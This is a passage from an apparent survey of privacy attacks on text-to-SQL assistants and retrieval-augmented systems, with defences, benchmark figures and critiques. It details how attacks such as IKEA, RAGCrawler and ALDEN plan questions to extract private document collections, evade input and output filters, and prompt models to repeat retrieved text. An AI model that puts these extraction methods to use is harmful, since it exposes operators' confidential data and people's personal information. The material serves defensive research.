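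A small model on the hospital's own computers first works out which words in the nurse's question refer to which parts of the database. Software then replaces the table's name with `T1`, the column names with `C1` to `C5` and the ward number with `V1`. The outside model returns something like `SELECT C1, C5 FROM T1 WHERE C2 = V1`. The hospital's software puts the real names back, and the nurse sees a query that contains `salary`.

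MaskSQL therefore protects the schema from the model provider but not from the person asking. Abedini and colleagues cite Klisura and Rios's attack among their reasons for concern, but MaskSQL would not stop it. If the hospital left the symbols in the query it shows, the nurse could no longer check the query but would still see how the tables join.

On 300 difficult BIRD questions, MaskSQL answered 55.7 percent correctly with GPT-4.1 as the outside model. GPT-4.1 answered 75.7 percent correctly when it saw the real names, and the best system that ran entirely on local models answered 50.7 percent correctly. MaskSQL still exposed some sensitive information to the provider, because it masked only 61 percent of the sensitive words in the questions and GPT-4.1 could infer about a quarter of the masked ones from context.

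### Training a model to refuse unsafe sequences

Suppose the hospital relaxes its rule and hides only which staff earn more than £60,000. A nurse could ask for the names of everyone on Ward 4, then for the names of those who earn £60,000 or less. Neither answer breaks the rule by itself, but anyone on the first list who is missing from the second must earn more than £60,000.

In *SAFENLIDB*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models to recognise such sequences. They used a larger model to generate 28,883 practice conversations about 2,000 artificial databases. Each conversation has one to three questions, a privacy rule in ordinary language and a label of safe or unsafe. The unsafe conversations follow nine patterns, including the subtraction trick above. They made some of the safe conversations by changing a critical query so that the attack no longer worked.

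The training data also include written reasoning, first about whether the next answer would break the rule given the earlier answers, then about the SQL. In a second stage, the model generates eight responses to each conversation and is then trained further to favour those with both the right verdict and the right SQL.

Liu and colleagues tested the models on SecureSQL, an existing benchmark of 932 cases, and ShieldSQL, their own set of 540 cases. Their main score is the percentage of cases correctly judged safe or unsafe, so both missed attacks and needless refusals lower it. Training raised Llama 3 8B's score from 54.9 to 64.4 percent on SecureSQL and from 52.4 to 84.6 percent on ShieldSQL. GPT-4o scored 60.2 and 79.1 percent without this training. ShieldSQL favors the trained model because the same process generated the test cases and the training data.

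The SecureSQL result hides a serious drop in the share of direct requests for protected data that the Llama model caught, from 74.1 percent before training to 45.0 percent after. The trained model did catch more of the attacks that rely on inference, 69.5 percent compared with 56.9 percent, and it refused far fewer safe questions. On ShieldSQL, it recognised 96 percent of subtraction attacks but only 64 percent of attacks padded with unrelated questions, which a patient questioner could easily add.

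The effect on correct answers to harmless questions depended on the model. On SecureSQL, Llama 3 8B improved from 29.4 to 51.0 percent, while Qwen2.5 7B fell from 57.2 to 48.4 percent. On ShieldSQL, both improved. Fei and Yang found a clearer drop when they trained models on individual permitted and forbidden questions. Violations by a SQL-specialised Llama model on Spider fell from 50.4 to 5.6 percent, but its correct answers to permitted questions also fell, from 60.5 to 45.2 percent, because it refused so many of them.

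A model trained this way should refuse the nurse's original question. But it still receives the full schema and uses the schema's real names in every query it considers safe. ShieldSQL conversations average only about two questions, so the tests cannot show whether the model would notice an attack spread over dozens.

### Blocking names as the model writes

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

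$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Setting a token's score to $-\infty$ makes its probability zero, so the model cannot choose it. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) uses this to enforce permissions. Whenever the query needs a column name, the paper's software works out from the preceding SQL how the query would use the column, then blocks every column the rules forbid for that use.

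The rules put each column in one of four classes. A query may use public columns anywhere but may not use hidden ones at all. It may use condition-only columns to filter rows or join tables but not display them, and it may use aggregate-only columns only inside a count, sum or average. If `salary` is aggregate-only, the software blocks it directly after `SELECT` but allows it inside `AVG()`. The nurse might then get `SELECT AVG(salary) FROM staff WHERE ward = 4`, which gives the ward's average without listing individual salaries. If `salary` is hidden, the model has to use another column, or the system refuses.

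Miyamoto and colleagues tested three open-weight models on 1,034 Spider questions and 1,534 BIRD questions, using automatically assigned rules. They also used 19,624 questions from *Role-Conditioned Refusals*. No query broke the column rules in any of these tests. When the models received the rules only in the prompt, between 4.8 and 42.4 percent of their Spider queries broke them.

The zero results from the design, so the loss of accuracy on permitted questions is more informative. The next table gives the share of these questions answered correctly, first with the rules in the prompt and then with blocking.

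| Model | Spider, % correct | BIRD, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 58.8 / 47.2 | 17.7 / 11.4 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 51.2 / 35.5 | 16.9 / 11.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 33.8 / 48.2 | 4.9 / 18.2 |

The two smaller models lost accuracy, but the largest became more accurate, apparently because it had refused too many questions when it had to apply the rules itself.

The guarantee covers only one query at a time and a restricted form of SQL, which includes 92 to 93 percent of the benchmarks' official answers. The operator also needs access to the model's scores, so the method does not work with models available only through an outside company's service. More importantly, the method controls how a query uses a column but does not necessarily hide that the column exists. For example, a nurse who sees `AVG(salary)` in a query learns that there is a salary column. Only the hidden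 class keeps a column's name out of the query, and even then the name stays in the prompt.

### Checking the finished query

A system can also let the model write freely and check the result before showing it. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, one model writes the SQL and a second compares it with the user's permissions. When GPT-4o mini did both jobs, it refused 86 percent of forbidden requests on Spider and 95 percent on BIRD, compared with 71 and 76 percent when it wrote and decided in a single step. The share of permitted Spider questions that got correct SQL rose from 41.7 to 67.6 percent. The checker was less reliable with long lists of permissions, and its F1 score for refusals on BIRD fell from 0.90 with short lists to 0.69 with long ones.

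Miyamoto and colleagues had worse results with their version of this design. For Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B on Spider, it reduced rule-breaking queries from 30.7 to 13.0 percent but cut correct answers from 58.8 to 34.5 percent. The larger loss of correct answers is probably because both the writer and the checker were given the rules and either could refuse.

An ordinary program can check names without a second language model. It can list the columns in a query, as Fei and Yang's did when they prepared their benchmark, and compare them with the nurse's permissions. Miyamoto and colleagues tried something close to this as a baseline. Whenever a check found a violation, the model received an explanation and could try again up to three times. With this check, Claude Opus 4.5 broke the rules on 0.5 percent of Spider questions and answered 76.9 percent of the permitted ones correctly. On BIRD, the figures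 were 5.0 and 46.1 percent.

The remaining violations were queries that the system returned even though its last attempt had failed. Refusing at that point should eliminate nearly all of them. For an operator who can use a strong commercial model, this looks like a better option than blocking tokens in a small one.

### What a hidden column still gives away

Even if the hospital filters the schema and checks every query so that no SQL containing `salary` reaches the nurse, some information can still leak.

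Guesses are less dangerous than the benchmark counts suggest. If the model has never seen the hospital's schema and nothing in the prompt points to `salary`, that name in a query is only a guess, which the nurse could have made too. Information leaks when the system tests the guess. A database may report that the user lacks permission to read a real column, but that an invented column does not exist. A questioner could find real columns by trying likely names one by one, unless the interface gives the same reply in both cases.

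Visible columns can also hint at what is hidden. For example, `salary_grade_id` would suggest a table of salary grades. Visible columns may even contain the answer. The hospital's rules don't prevent the model from multiplying `hourly_wage` by `hours_worked`, which comes close to the forbidden figure. Fei and Yang give the same example but leave it out of their benchmark because permissions on individual columns cannot express a ban on combining them.

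Refusals can also reveal a database's structure. If the nurse asks about salaries and the assistant says access is denied, but it says it has no such data when asked about shoe sizes, the nurse can conclude that the hospital records salaries. A model with the full schema can tell these cases apart, but a filtered schema gives it no basis for doing so. A fixed refusal phrase, which both Miyamoto and colleagues and *Role-Conditioned Refusals* use, helps only if the system also uses it for data the database does not contain. The benchmarks do not test this, because the full database can answer every question in them.

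Filtering also fails if the model learned the name earlier. An operator may fine-tune a model, or train it further, on its own analysts' past queries. If those queries mention `staff.salary`, the model could reproduce the name for a nurse whose prompt omits it. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* warns that models tuned to one organisation could cross role boundaries in this way, although its experiments do not test that. The straightforward remedy is to train a separate set of adjustments for each role, using only queries that role may see. Fei and Yang consider this costly and hard to scale.

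### Results without the SQL

An operator can avoid much of this by never showing the SQL. The nurse would ask for the average wage on Ward 4 and receive only a number, so Klisura and Rios's questioner would have no SQL to read. The operator would also have to rename the column headings in any table of results, since databases normally label each column of output with its real name.

Hiding the query makes it harder for users to check the work. In Fei and Yang's tests, even the best model gave a correct and permitted query for only 67 percent of the permitted BIRD questions. An analyst who sees only a number cannot tell whether the model averaged the wrong column or left out half the ward. The argument for showing the query is weakening as models write more accurate SQL, but the errors that remain will be harder to notice without it.

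Filtering removes most of the conflict for staff. A query written from the nurse's own part of the schema should contain only names that the nurse may know, so the hospital can check the query and then show it. Customers and the public are a harder case because they may be entitled to an answer but not to any table names, so the operator has good reason to show them only results.

Hiding the SQL does not protect the data in those results. An answer about average pay still reveals that the hospital records pay. A questioner can also combine many such answers, which operators address by adding noise or auditing past queries.

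## Recovering a private document collection through ordinary questions

A RAG system fetches only a few passages for each question, usually between three and ten in the experiments below. A private collection may contain thousands, so recovering all of them requires questions that keep returning new passages. Asking more questions is not enough, because two questions on the same subject often return the same passages.

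Suppose the invented clinic connects its assistant to a collection of treatment notes, and the assistant reads three notes per question. Ten questions could draw on 30 different notes, but if all ten are about knee pain, they may draw on only five or six. A question about something the clinic does not treat is wasted too. Each new question must differ enough from the earlier ones to reach new notes while staying close enough to the clinic's work to get an answer.

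He and colleagues define formally what it means to choose questions adaptively. An adaptive strategy $\mathcal{A}$ draws question $q_i$ from a probability distribution that depends on the history $H_{i-1}$ of earlier questions and their responses $r$:

$$q_i \sim P_{\mathcal{A}}(\cdot \mid H_{i-1}), \qquad H_{i-1} = (q_1, r_1), \dots, (q_{i-1}, r_{i-1})$$

With a fixed script, the history makes no difference. The attacker's aim is to maximise the number of documents in the collection $D$ that the $n$ responses reproduce:

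$$\left|\{\, d \in D : \min_{i \le n} \text{dist}(d, \phi(r_i)) \le \tau \,\}\right|$$

$\phi$ strips a response down to the extracted text, and "dist" measures how far that text is from the document, for example by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. The threshold $\tau$ allows for small differences in spelling, spacing or phrasing, so near-copies count as successful extractions. Later attacks choose questions adaptively in the same sense but define success differently, which makes their headline figures hard to compare.

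### Early adaptive attacks

Jiang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *RAG-Thief*, exploited the way operators cut documents into passages. Once the questioner has one passage, a language model writes five guesses at the text before it and five at the text after it, then bases new questions on them. Neighbouring passages cover similar material and sometimes share a few sentences, so a rough guess is often enough to retrieve the next one. Without knowing the subject in advance, RAG-Thief recovered 69 to 73 percent of the opening chapters of a Harry Potter novel within 200 questions. It recovered only 51 to 58 percent of a set of medical dialogues and a set of company emails, where one text does not lead into the next. Each collection had just 100 passages.

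*Pirates of the RAG*, by Di Maio, Cosci and colleagues, describes an attack in which the questioner keeps a scored list of topics. When asking about a topic returns a passage the questioner already has, that topic's score falls, so the questioner gradually turns to other topics. The attack stops when every score reaches zero.

In both attacks, each question includes a command for the model to reproduce the retrieved text. The resulting passages are easy to recognise and copy, but a filter could detect the command.

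### How IKEA chooses its questions

Wang and colleagues presented IKEA, short for Implicit Knowledge Extraction Attack, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The attack leaves out the command and collects the target system's ordinary answers. It relies on cosine similarity, written $s$ below, which compares the embeddings of two texts and is close to 1 when their meanings are close.

IKEA starts from the general subject of the collection. A language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, proposes topic words. IKEA keeps words with a similarity of at least 0.3 to the subject and at most 0.5 to each other, so that the list covers different parts of the subject. The model then writes a broad, natural question around one of the words and rewrites it if the question's similarity to the word is below 0.7. In one example, where the subject was Pokémon and the word was "poison", the model asked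 what role poison plays in Pokémon battles. The target system's answer included attack names and damage figures from several versions of one trading card.

Some topic words lead nowhere, so IKEA learns from unproductive questions. A word gets a penalty of 10 if it is close to a question that the target system declined to answer, and a penalty of 7 if it is close to one whose answer had little to do with the question. If $\Psi(w)$ is minus the total penalty for the word $w$, the probability of choosing that word next is

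$$P(w) = \frac{e^{\Psi(w)}}{\sum_{w'} e^{\Psi(w')}}$$

A penalty of 10 makes a word about 22,000 times less likely to come up than a word with no penalty. In practice, one refusal removes the word and its close neighbours from the list.

After a productive question, IKEA moves to a nearby topic. The language model proposes new words based on the question $q$ and the answer $r$, and IKEA considers only those that satisfy

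$$s(w, r) \ge \gamma \, s(q, r), \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

From these words, IKEA picks the one least similar to the question. Suppose a question to the clinic about knee pain has a similarity of 0.8 to its answer, so that a new topic needs a similarity of at least 0.4 to that answer. "Knee brace" might score 0.7, "physiotherapy" 0.5 and "travel vaccines" 0.1. Travel vaccines fall below the minimum, and IKEA chooses physiotherapy over the knee brace because it is less similar to the question. The minimum is lower when the question and answer are less alike. Wang and colleagues take a large difference between them as a sign that the questioner has reached the edge of a group of related documents and should move to a more distant topic.

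IKEA keeps moving in this way until the target system refuses, or until the latest question or answer has a similarity above 0.6 to an earlier one. It then draws another word from the list.

### Results against filters

Wang and colleagues tested IKEA on about 112,000 medical dialogues, 26,000 entries about Harry Potter and 1,270 about Pokémon. They protected the target system by screening both questions and answers. One model judged the intention behind each question, and they warned this model in its prompt that attackers might ask implicitly. They also used a keyword filter to catch suspicious terms and instructed the target model not to obey malicious requests. The output filter compared each answer with the retrieved passages and blocked it if the overlap reached 0.5 on ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order.

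The main measure, extraction efficiency, is $U/(kN)$, where $U$ is the number of distinct passages fetched, $k$ is the number fetched per question and $N$ is the number of questions, so $kN$ is the most that could have been fetched. Passages fetched for a refused or blocked answer do not count towards $U$. The table gives the efficiency of three attacks over 256 questions to a system built on Llama 3.1 8B, first with no filter, then with the input filters, then with the output filter. DGEA is an older attack that uses a jailbreak.

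| Attack | Medical dialogues | Harry Potter | Pokémon |
|---|---|---|---|
| IKEA | 0.87 / 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.67 / 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.61 / 0.56 / 0.58 |
| RAG-Thief | 0.29 / 0 / 0.36 | 0.21 / 0 / 0.11 | 0.17 / 0 / 0.14 |
| DGEA | 0.41 / 0 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0 / 0.02 | 0.29 / 0 / 0 |

The input filters stopped both older attacks completely and made almost no difference to IKEA. RAG-Thief did slightly better on the medical dialogues with the output filter than without it, so differences of a few points in this table probably mean little.

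IKEA can score high on efficiency while extracting only a small part of a collection. *Silent Leaks* states in its introduction that IKEA extracts over 91 percent of text chunks, but 0.91 is an efficiency score. In one of the paper's tests, four passages reach the model per question. If the same holds here, 256 questions could fetch at most 1,024 passages. An efficiency of 0.87 on the medical dialogues would then mean about 890 passages, or 0.8 percent of the collection. On Pokémon, the efficiency was only 0.61, but that would be about 625 passages, nearly half of the collection. Efficiency is easy to keep high when a collection is so large that questions rarely retrieve the same passage twice.

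To see what the selection rules contribute, Wang and colleagues had a language model write 256 questions without them. These questions had an efficiency of 0.45 on the medical dialogues, 0.37 on Harry Potter and 0.29 on Pokémon, roughly half of IKEA's. Both versions asked the same number of questions, so this is better evidence for careful questioning than Klisura and Rios's experiment. Much of the benefit may come from the spread-out list of topic words. In a shorter test of 128 questions on the medical dialogues, choosing words from that list at random already gave an efficiency of 0.73. Adding either the penalties or the moves to nearby topics raised this to about 0.88, and using both gave 0.92.

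The wording of the questions mattered at least as much. With DeepSeek-V3 as the target model, IKEA's natural questions had an efficiency of 0.92 on Harry Potter. A template that demanded all detailed information about each topic reached only 0.15, because most of its requests failed.

IKEA also works when the collection's subject is not known beforehand. In this variant, the questioner asks both the target system and a model without the collection about 20 general categories from Wikipedia, then infers the subject from the differences between their answers. With the inferred subject, IKEA's efficiency against the input filters was 0.83 on the medical dialogues, 0.65 on Harry Potter and 0.55 on Pokémon, almost the same as when the subject was known.

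Wang and colleagues did weaken IKEA by replacing a tenth of the retrieved passages with unrelated ones, which cut its efficiency on Pokémon from 0.56 to 0.13. But this defence also cut the system's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 94 percent to zero. That result is strange, since nine tenths of the passages were still relevant, and they do not explain it. Adding random noise to the retrieval step, a form of differential privacy, reduced IKEA's efficiency less.

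### What the paraphrased answers are worth

IKEA's answers are paraphrases, with a ROUGE-L overlap of about 0.27 with the retrieved passages. They are closer in meaning, with a similarity of 0.71 for the medical dialogues, but part of that comes from being on the same subject. When Wang and colleagues asked a model without the collection the same questions, its answers still scored 0.58 against those passages. For Pokémon, the scores were 0.66 with the collection and 0.58 without. The collection evidently added something, but much less than one would infer from the raw scores.

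A more practical test is whether a rival could use the answers to build a working product. Wang and colleagues used IKEA to ask 512 questions about a collection of 1,000 Pokémon entries, then loaded the answers into a new RAG system. This substitute got 43 percent of multiple-choice questions right when the original system had input filters and 41 percent when it had the output filter. Substitutes built from answers obtained with RAG-Thief and DGEA scored between 0 and 3 percent. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain IKEA's result, because the model was instructed to say it did not know unless the reference text contained the answer.

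The substitute scored about half as much on Pokémon as the original system, which got 92 to 94 percent in another of the paper's tests, although the abstract describes their performance as close. That description better fits a different experiment, in which a model used IKEA's extracted answers as reference text and got 92 percent of Pokémon questions right. That experiment probably asked about material IKEA had already extracted, whereas the substitute was asked about the whole collection. A competitor who asked the 512 questions would have gained a useful head start, but not an equivalent product.

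### Coverage as a planning problem

IKEA decides where to go next mainly by looking at its latest question and answer. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, argue that this leads it back to familiar ground, and that the questioner should plan using everything it has learned. They express the goal as coverage. If $D_k(q)$ is the set of $k$ documents that the target system fetches for question $q$, and $B$ is the query budget, the attacker wants

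$$\max_{q_1, \dots, q_B} \frac{\left|\, D_k(q_1) \cup \dots \cup D_k(q_B) \,\right|}{|D|}$$

The union counts each document once, however often the system fetches it. The value of the next question is therefore the number of new documents it should add. If $S$ is the set already fetched, the expected gain is

$$\Delta(q) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|D_k(q) \setminus S|\,\right]$$

A greedy questioner always asks the question with the largest expected gain. Suppose the clinic has nine treatment notes, labelled A to I, and a first question about knee pain has fetched A, B and C. The questioner can ask two more questions and has three to choose from:

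| Question | Similarity to the first question | Notes fetched | New notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises after a knee injury | 0.9 | A, B, D | 1 |
| Treatment for a sprained ankle | 0.6 | C, E, F | 2 |
| Vaccinations before travel | 0.2 | G, H, I | 3 |

A questioner that follows relevance asks about knee exercises and then the ankle, and ends with six of the nine notes. A greedy questioner ends with eight by asking about vaccinations, rather than knee exercises, before the ankle.

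In practice, the questioner does not know what each question will retrieve. If there is an even chance that the clinic has notes on travel vaccinations, and the assistant otherwise gives no useful answer, the expected gain is $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$ new notes. The ankle question, which is certain to retrieve two, is now the better choice. IKEA's limit on distance therefore makes some sense, even though staying close to known material is a poor goal in itself.

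Yao and colleagues prove that, with the same budget, a greedy questioner achieves on average at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the coverage of the best possible adaptive strategy. If that strategy could cover 80 percent of the documents, the greedy questioner would cover at least about 51 percent on average. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a question never adds more new documents when asked later than when asked earlier.

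It also makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the target system treats every question independently, so earlier questions do not affect what a later one fetches. A chatbot that remembers the conversation may break this assumption unless the attacker starts a new session each time. The second is that the questioner knows the true expected gain of every question it could ask. A real attacker cannot know this, because the target system does not reveal which documents it fetched.

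The model also treats the outcomes of different questions as independent. From an answer, the questioner learns which documents it has covered but gets no clue about what an unasked question would retrieve. A practical questioner depends on such clues, so the guarantee applies to an ideal attacker and not to the program that Yao and colleagues built.

### A crawler guided by a knowledge graph

Their program, RAGCrawler, estimates the gain by recording what it has learned in a knowledge graph, which stores facts as entities joined by named relations. This graph belongs to the questioner and is separate from the graphs that some target systems use to store their own documents.

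Yao and colleagues illustrate the method with a company's technical support assistant. After each answer, a language model extracts the facts, such as the cause of a replication fault and its fix, and adds them to the graph. The model then rereads the answer for facts it missed, and the program merges different names for the same thing. If the graph now shows fixes for the replication fault and an authentication fault but none for a storage fault, the missing fix is a promising gap because the support documents probably contain it.

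RAGCrawler measures such gaps by comparing an entity with others of the same type. The size of a gap is the average number of links of the missing kind across all entities of that type. If the graph contains ten faults and eight of them are linked to one fix each, the other two each have a gap of 0.8.

The program scores each entity partly by the size of its largest gap. It also favours entities with few links, which it has probably explored less, and entities whose earlier questions have added the most to the graph on average. It adds a bonus for entities it has rarely tried, to reduce the influence of luck in early questions. It then picks at random from the highest-scoring entities, with higher scores more likely to be chosen. If the chosen entity's largest gap is among the top tenth in the graph, the language model writes a question about that gap. Otherwise, it writes a more open question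 about the entity and its surroundings.

Before sending a question, RAGCrawler compares it with all earlier ones. If its similarity to any of them is 0.8 or more, RAGCrawler discards the question and picks another entity. A discarded question, a refusal or an empty answer lowers the score of the entity the question was based on.

For their main experiment, Yao and colleagues sampled 1,000 documents from each of four public collections. The target system fetched ten documents per question, and each attack was limited to 1,000 questions. The table shows coverage in percent, averaged over four target models.

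| Collection | RAG-Thief | IKEA | RAGCrawler |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID, biomedical research | 10 | 18 | 49 |
| SciDocs, scientific papers | 5 | 50 | 65 |
| NFCorpus, consumer health | 9 | 52 | 77 |
| Healthcare, medical dialogues | 15 | 64 | 76 |

RAGCrawler covered 66.8 percent of a collection on average, compared with 46.1 percent for IKEA and 9.6 percent for RAG-Thief. RAG-Thief extracted nothing from GPT-4o mini, which evidently refused its commands. RAGCrawler covered between 46 and 80 percent of the collections behind the same model.

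These collections are small, and the number of questions allowed is generous. A thousand questions retrieve 10,000 documents in total, counting repeats, which is ten times the size of each collection. RAGCrawler still missed a third of the documents in the collections. Yao and colleagues also ran tests with 2,000 documents, but real company collections can contain millions.

TREC-COVID was the hardest collection for IKEA and RAGCrawler. With Llama 3 as the target model, IKEA had covered 16.1 percent of it after 1,000 questions and only 19.6 percent after 5,000. The retrieval software was partly responsible. When Yao and colleagues replaced the target system's embedding model, RAGCrawler's coverage of TREC-COVID rose from 49.4 to 76.5 percent and IKEA's rose to 39.1 percent.

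IKEA's starting topic also lowered its coverage on TREC-COVID. In another test, the attacks had to infer the topic from one answer, and they produced a vague phrase about medical research instead of "COVID-19". With that phrase, IKEA's coverage more than doubled, again to 39.1 percent. On SciDocs, however, a poorly inferred topic cut its coverage from 51.3 to 10.8 percent. RAGCrawler lost only about five to seven points on each of these collections. Its advantage over IKEA on TREC-COVID is therefore partly due to an unlucky topic phrase, but its coverage depends less on the phrase, which is useful to an attacker who cannot tell which phrases will work well.

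RAGCrawler's success does not seem to depend on a strong questioner. With Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, it covered 71.3 percent of the collections on average, compared with 69.0 percent for the usual questioner against the same target. Yao and colleagues conclude that RAGCrawler's success comes mostly from its planning. They put the cost of running the questioner at 33 to 53 cents per collection, excluding the target service's charges.

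Defences that check one question at a time did little to stop the attacks. A model that checked the questions for bad intent flagged 1.07 percent of them. Yao and colleagues also had the target system rewrite each question to clarify it and remove any hostile purpose. This increased RAGCrawler's average coverage from 69.0 to 74.1 percent, probably because clearer questions retrieved more useful documents. RAG-Thief's coverage rose far more, from 15 to 58 percent, because the rewriting removed the commands that had exposed the attack.

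### ALDEN and the total that exceeds the maximum

*ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) again uses commands, but chooses its subjects more carefully than the early attacks did. A model with one billion parameters writes a natural question, and the program adds a command to repeat the retrieved text. ALDEN then extracts keywords from the returned passages, groups similar ones and uses the size of each group to estimate how much of the collection covers that topic.

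The estimate could trap the questioner, because asking about the largest topic brings back more of the same and makes that topic look larger still. To prevent this, Lyu and colleagues update the topic weights $P$ in each round $\tau$ by the rule

$$P \leftarrow P + \lambda^{\tau} P, \qquad \lambda = 0.9$$

They write that the rule lowers the weight of frequent topics and promotes rare ones. As printed, the rule multiplies every weight by the same factor, $1 + \lambda^{\tau}$, so a rare topic can never overtake a common one. The normalisation that follows makes the weights more even but keeps their order.

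ALDEN's variety more likely comes from its other steps. It picks the topic with the highest weight, then adds topics that are as far as possible from those already chosen. It writes a candidate question for each topic and prefers questions that overlap least with earlier ones. In a test on medical dialogues, choosing topics by their distance from one another yielded 590 unique passages, compared with 392 for random selection.

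In the main experiment, each attack asked 250 questions and the target system fetched three passages per question, so an attack could extract at most 750 passages. With no prior knowledge of the subject, ALDEN extracted 594 unique passages, or 79 percent of the maximum, from a collection of medical dialogues when the target system used Llama 2 7B. Lyu and colleagues report 419 for the method of Di Maio and colleagues and 220 for RAG-Thief. When the system used GPT-4, ALDEN extracted 688 passages, or 92 percent.

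The paper also reports the total number of leaked passages, including repeats, which for ALDEN is 1,182 against Llama 2 and 1,714 against GPT-4. If a passage counts once each time the system fetches it, the total cannot exceed 750. Lyu and colleagues do not explain the excess. In another of their tests, one of the older attacks has a total of exactly 750 against GPT-4, which suggests that they intended 750 to be the maximum. The program that reads the answers may have split some passages into several pieces, or counted a passage again when the model repeated it within one answer.

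If the program counted pieces, some of the 594 unique passages could also be pieces, although the program removes near-duplicates. The unique count was similar in two further runs with apparently the same set-up (590 and 602), while the total varied between 964 and 1,024. None of the unique counts in the paper's main results exceeds 750. The figure of 594 is therefore usable with some caution, but the totals are not.

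ALDEN's estimate of the topics seems good enough, since the questioner extracted only slightly more when Lyu and colleagues gave it the true distribution of topics. When they had the target system paraphrase each question first, ALDEN still extracted most of what it had before. They did not test ALDEN against filters like those that completely stopped RAG-Thief in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

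### Copies, paraphrases and substitutes

The passages ALDEN extracts are almost exact copies, with a ROUGE-L score of 98.9 out of 100 in attacks on Llama 2. Such copying counts as success under He and colleagues' definition, and it matters most for privacy because a copy includes any names, addresses or phone numbers in the original. When ALDEN searched the medical dialogues for personal information, 62 percent of its questions to Llama 2 revealed at least one such item.

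IKEA would achieve almost nothing by the same definition, because the output filter blocked answers that overlapped too much with a document, and the answers that got through were unlikely to count as copies. This should do little to reassure a company worried about piracy, since a rival can use a reworded treatment guideline or repair procedure just as well as the original.

Paraphrased knowledge is harder to count. Wang and colleagues' efficiency metric and Yao and colleagues' coverage metric both count every passage the target system fetches, unless it refuses to answer. If the system fetches ten documents and bases its answer on one, the score rises as though all ten had leaked, even though the attacker sees only the answer. Coverage of 66.8 percent is therefore an upper limit on the share of documents that contributed to the information RAGCrawler obtained.

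Yao and colleagues also measured how similar each document was to the extracted answer that matched it best. The average similarity was 0.605 for RAGCrawler and 0.559 for IKEA, a much smaller difference than in coverage. They did not report the similarity for answers from a model without access to the collection, so it is unclear how much of either score is due to leaked content.

Building a substitute system avoids some of these problems because it tests whether the stolen material can be used to answer questions. Yao and colleagues built substitutes for three of their collections and asked them questions from the original benchmarks. The substitutes built from RAGCrawler's material answered 38 percent of the questions on TREC-COVID and SciDocs and 53 percent on NFCorpus, and refused the rest. Any response other than a refusal counted as a success, even if it was incorrect. The similarity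 between the substitutes' answers and the original system's ranged from 0.59 to 0.70.

IKEA's substitute for SciDocs answered only 1.8 percent of the questions, even though IKEA had led the target system to fetch 51.3 percent of the documents. Yao and colleagues suggest that the substitute's material came from too limited a part of the collection, but with half of the documents fetched, that can hardly be the whole explanation. More likely, IKEA's broad questions produced general answers that left out the details needed for the benchmark.

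## Recovering a knowledge graph one entity at a time

Some RAG systems retrieve from a knowledge graph instead of separate passages. To build the graph, the operator has a language model read the documents, list the people, places and things they mention, and record how these entities are linked. When a question arrives, the software finds the entities closest to it in meaning and follows their links to neighbouring entities. It then puts the results into the model's input, usually as tables or lists. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Graphs Don't Stay Secret*, write this input as

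$$C_q = V(q) \oplus R(q) \oplus T(q)$$

where $V(q)$ is the set of entities retrieved for question $q$, $R(q)$ is the set of links between them, and $T(q)$ is the text that describes both.

The design suits questions whose answers are spread across several documents. It also makes the next question easy to choose, because a good answer about one entity includes the names of its neighbours. The operator has already built the graph, whereas Yao and colleagues' crawler had to build its own from answers about a text collection.

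Suppose a hospital's staff assistant answers from such a graph, and the questioner knows only that there is a Ward 4.

| Question | Links in the answer | New entities |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs Ward 4, and what research does it do? | Dr Osei *heads* Ward 4; Ward 4 *hosts* the sleep trial | Dr Osei, sleep trial |
| What else is Dr Osei responsible for? | Dr Osei *sits on* the drugs committee | Drugs committee |
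| What is the sleep trial testing? | The sleep trial *tests* Somerin; Halden *funds* the sleep trial | Somerin, Halden |
| What has the drugs committee approved? | The drugs committee *approved* Somerin | None |

The last answer names no new entity but contains the most sensitive link. Dr Osei sits on the committee that approved a drug now on trial in Dr Osei's own ward. The hospital may mention all six entities on its website, but only the links between them suggest a conflict of interest.

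### Retrieving more and asking more

Liu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how much such systems leak. They built graphs from 5,000 documents from Enron's emails and 5,000 from a set of medical dialogues, using two open-source programs, Microsoft GraphRAG and LightRAG. The target models were DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Turbo and GPT-4o mini. Each attack sent 250 questions, prepared in advance and not adapted to the answers. Every question included a command to list the entities and links the system had retrieved.

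In a targeted attack on the emails, Microsoft GraphRAG with Qwen-Turbo revealed on average 74 percent of the entities and 74 percent of the links it had retrieved. An ordinary RAG system revealed 10 percent of the entities and 6 percent of the links. The wording of the command strongly affected the results. On the medical dialogues, a shorter command that asked for the same lists extracted 1 percent of the retrieved links, compared with 72 percent for the full command.

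Liu and colleagues also conclude that graph systems leak less of the original text, but their figures do not show this. They sent the ordinary system the same command, which asks for entities and links, so it was unlikely to repeat passages. In the untargeted attack on the emails, the ordinary system repeated one extract of source text, while Microsoft GraphRAG repeated 109.

The researchers varied the number of entities and links fetched per question from 5 to 15. The share leaked was lowest at 5, higher at 10, and then levelled off, often above 70 percent. Even when the share stays constant, fetching more leaks more in total. The researchers write that an adversary can extract more by raising the number fetched, but the operator sets that number, so the result is better read as a reason for operators to retrieve less.

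Leakage also grew with the number of questions. In the targeted attack on the medical graph, the share of entities revealed at least once rose from about 5 percent after 50 questions to over 27 percent after 250, or from roughly 600 to 3,300 of the graph's 12,283 entities. Five times as many questions revealed at least five times as many entities, so the attack was not yet running out of new ones.

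### Following the links

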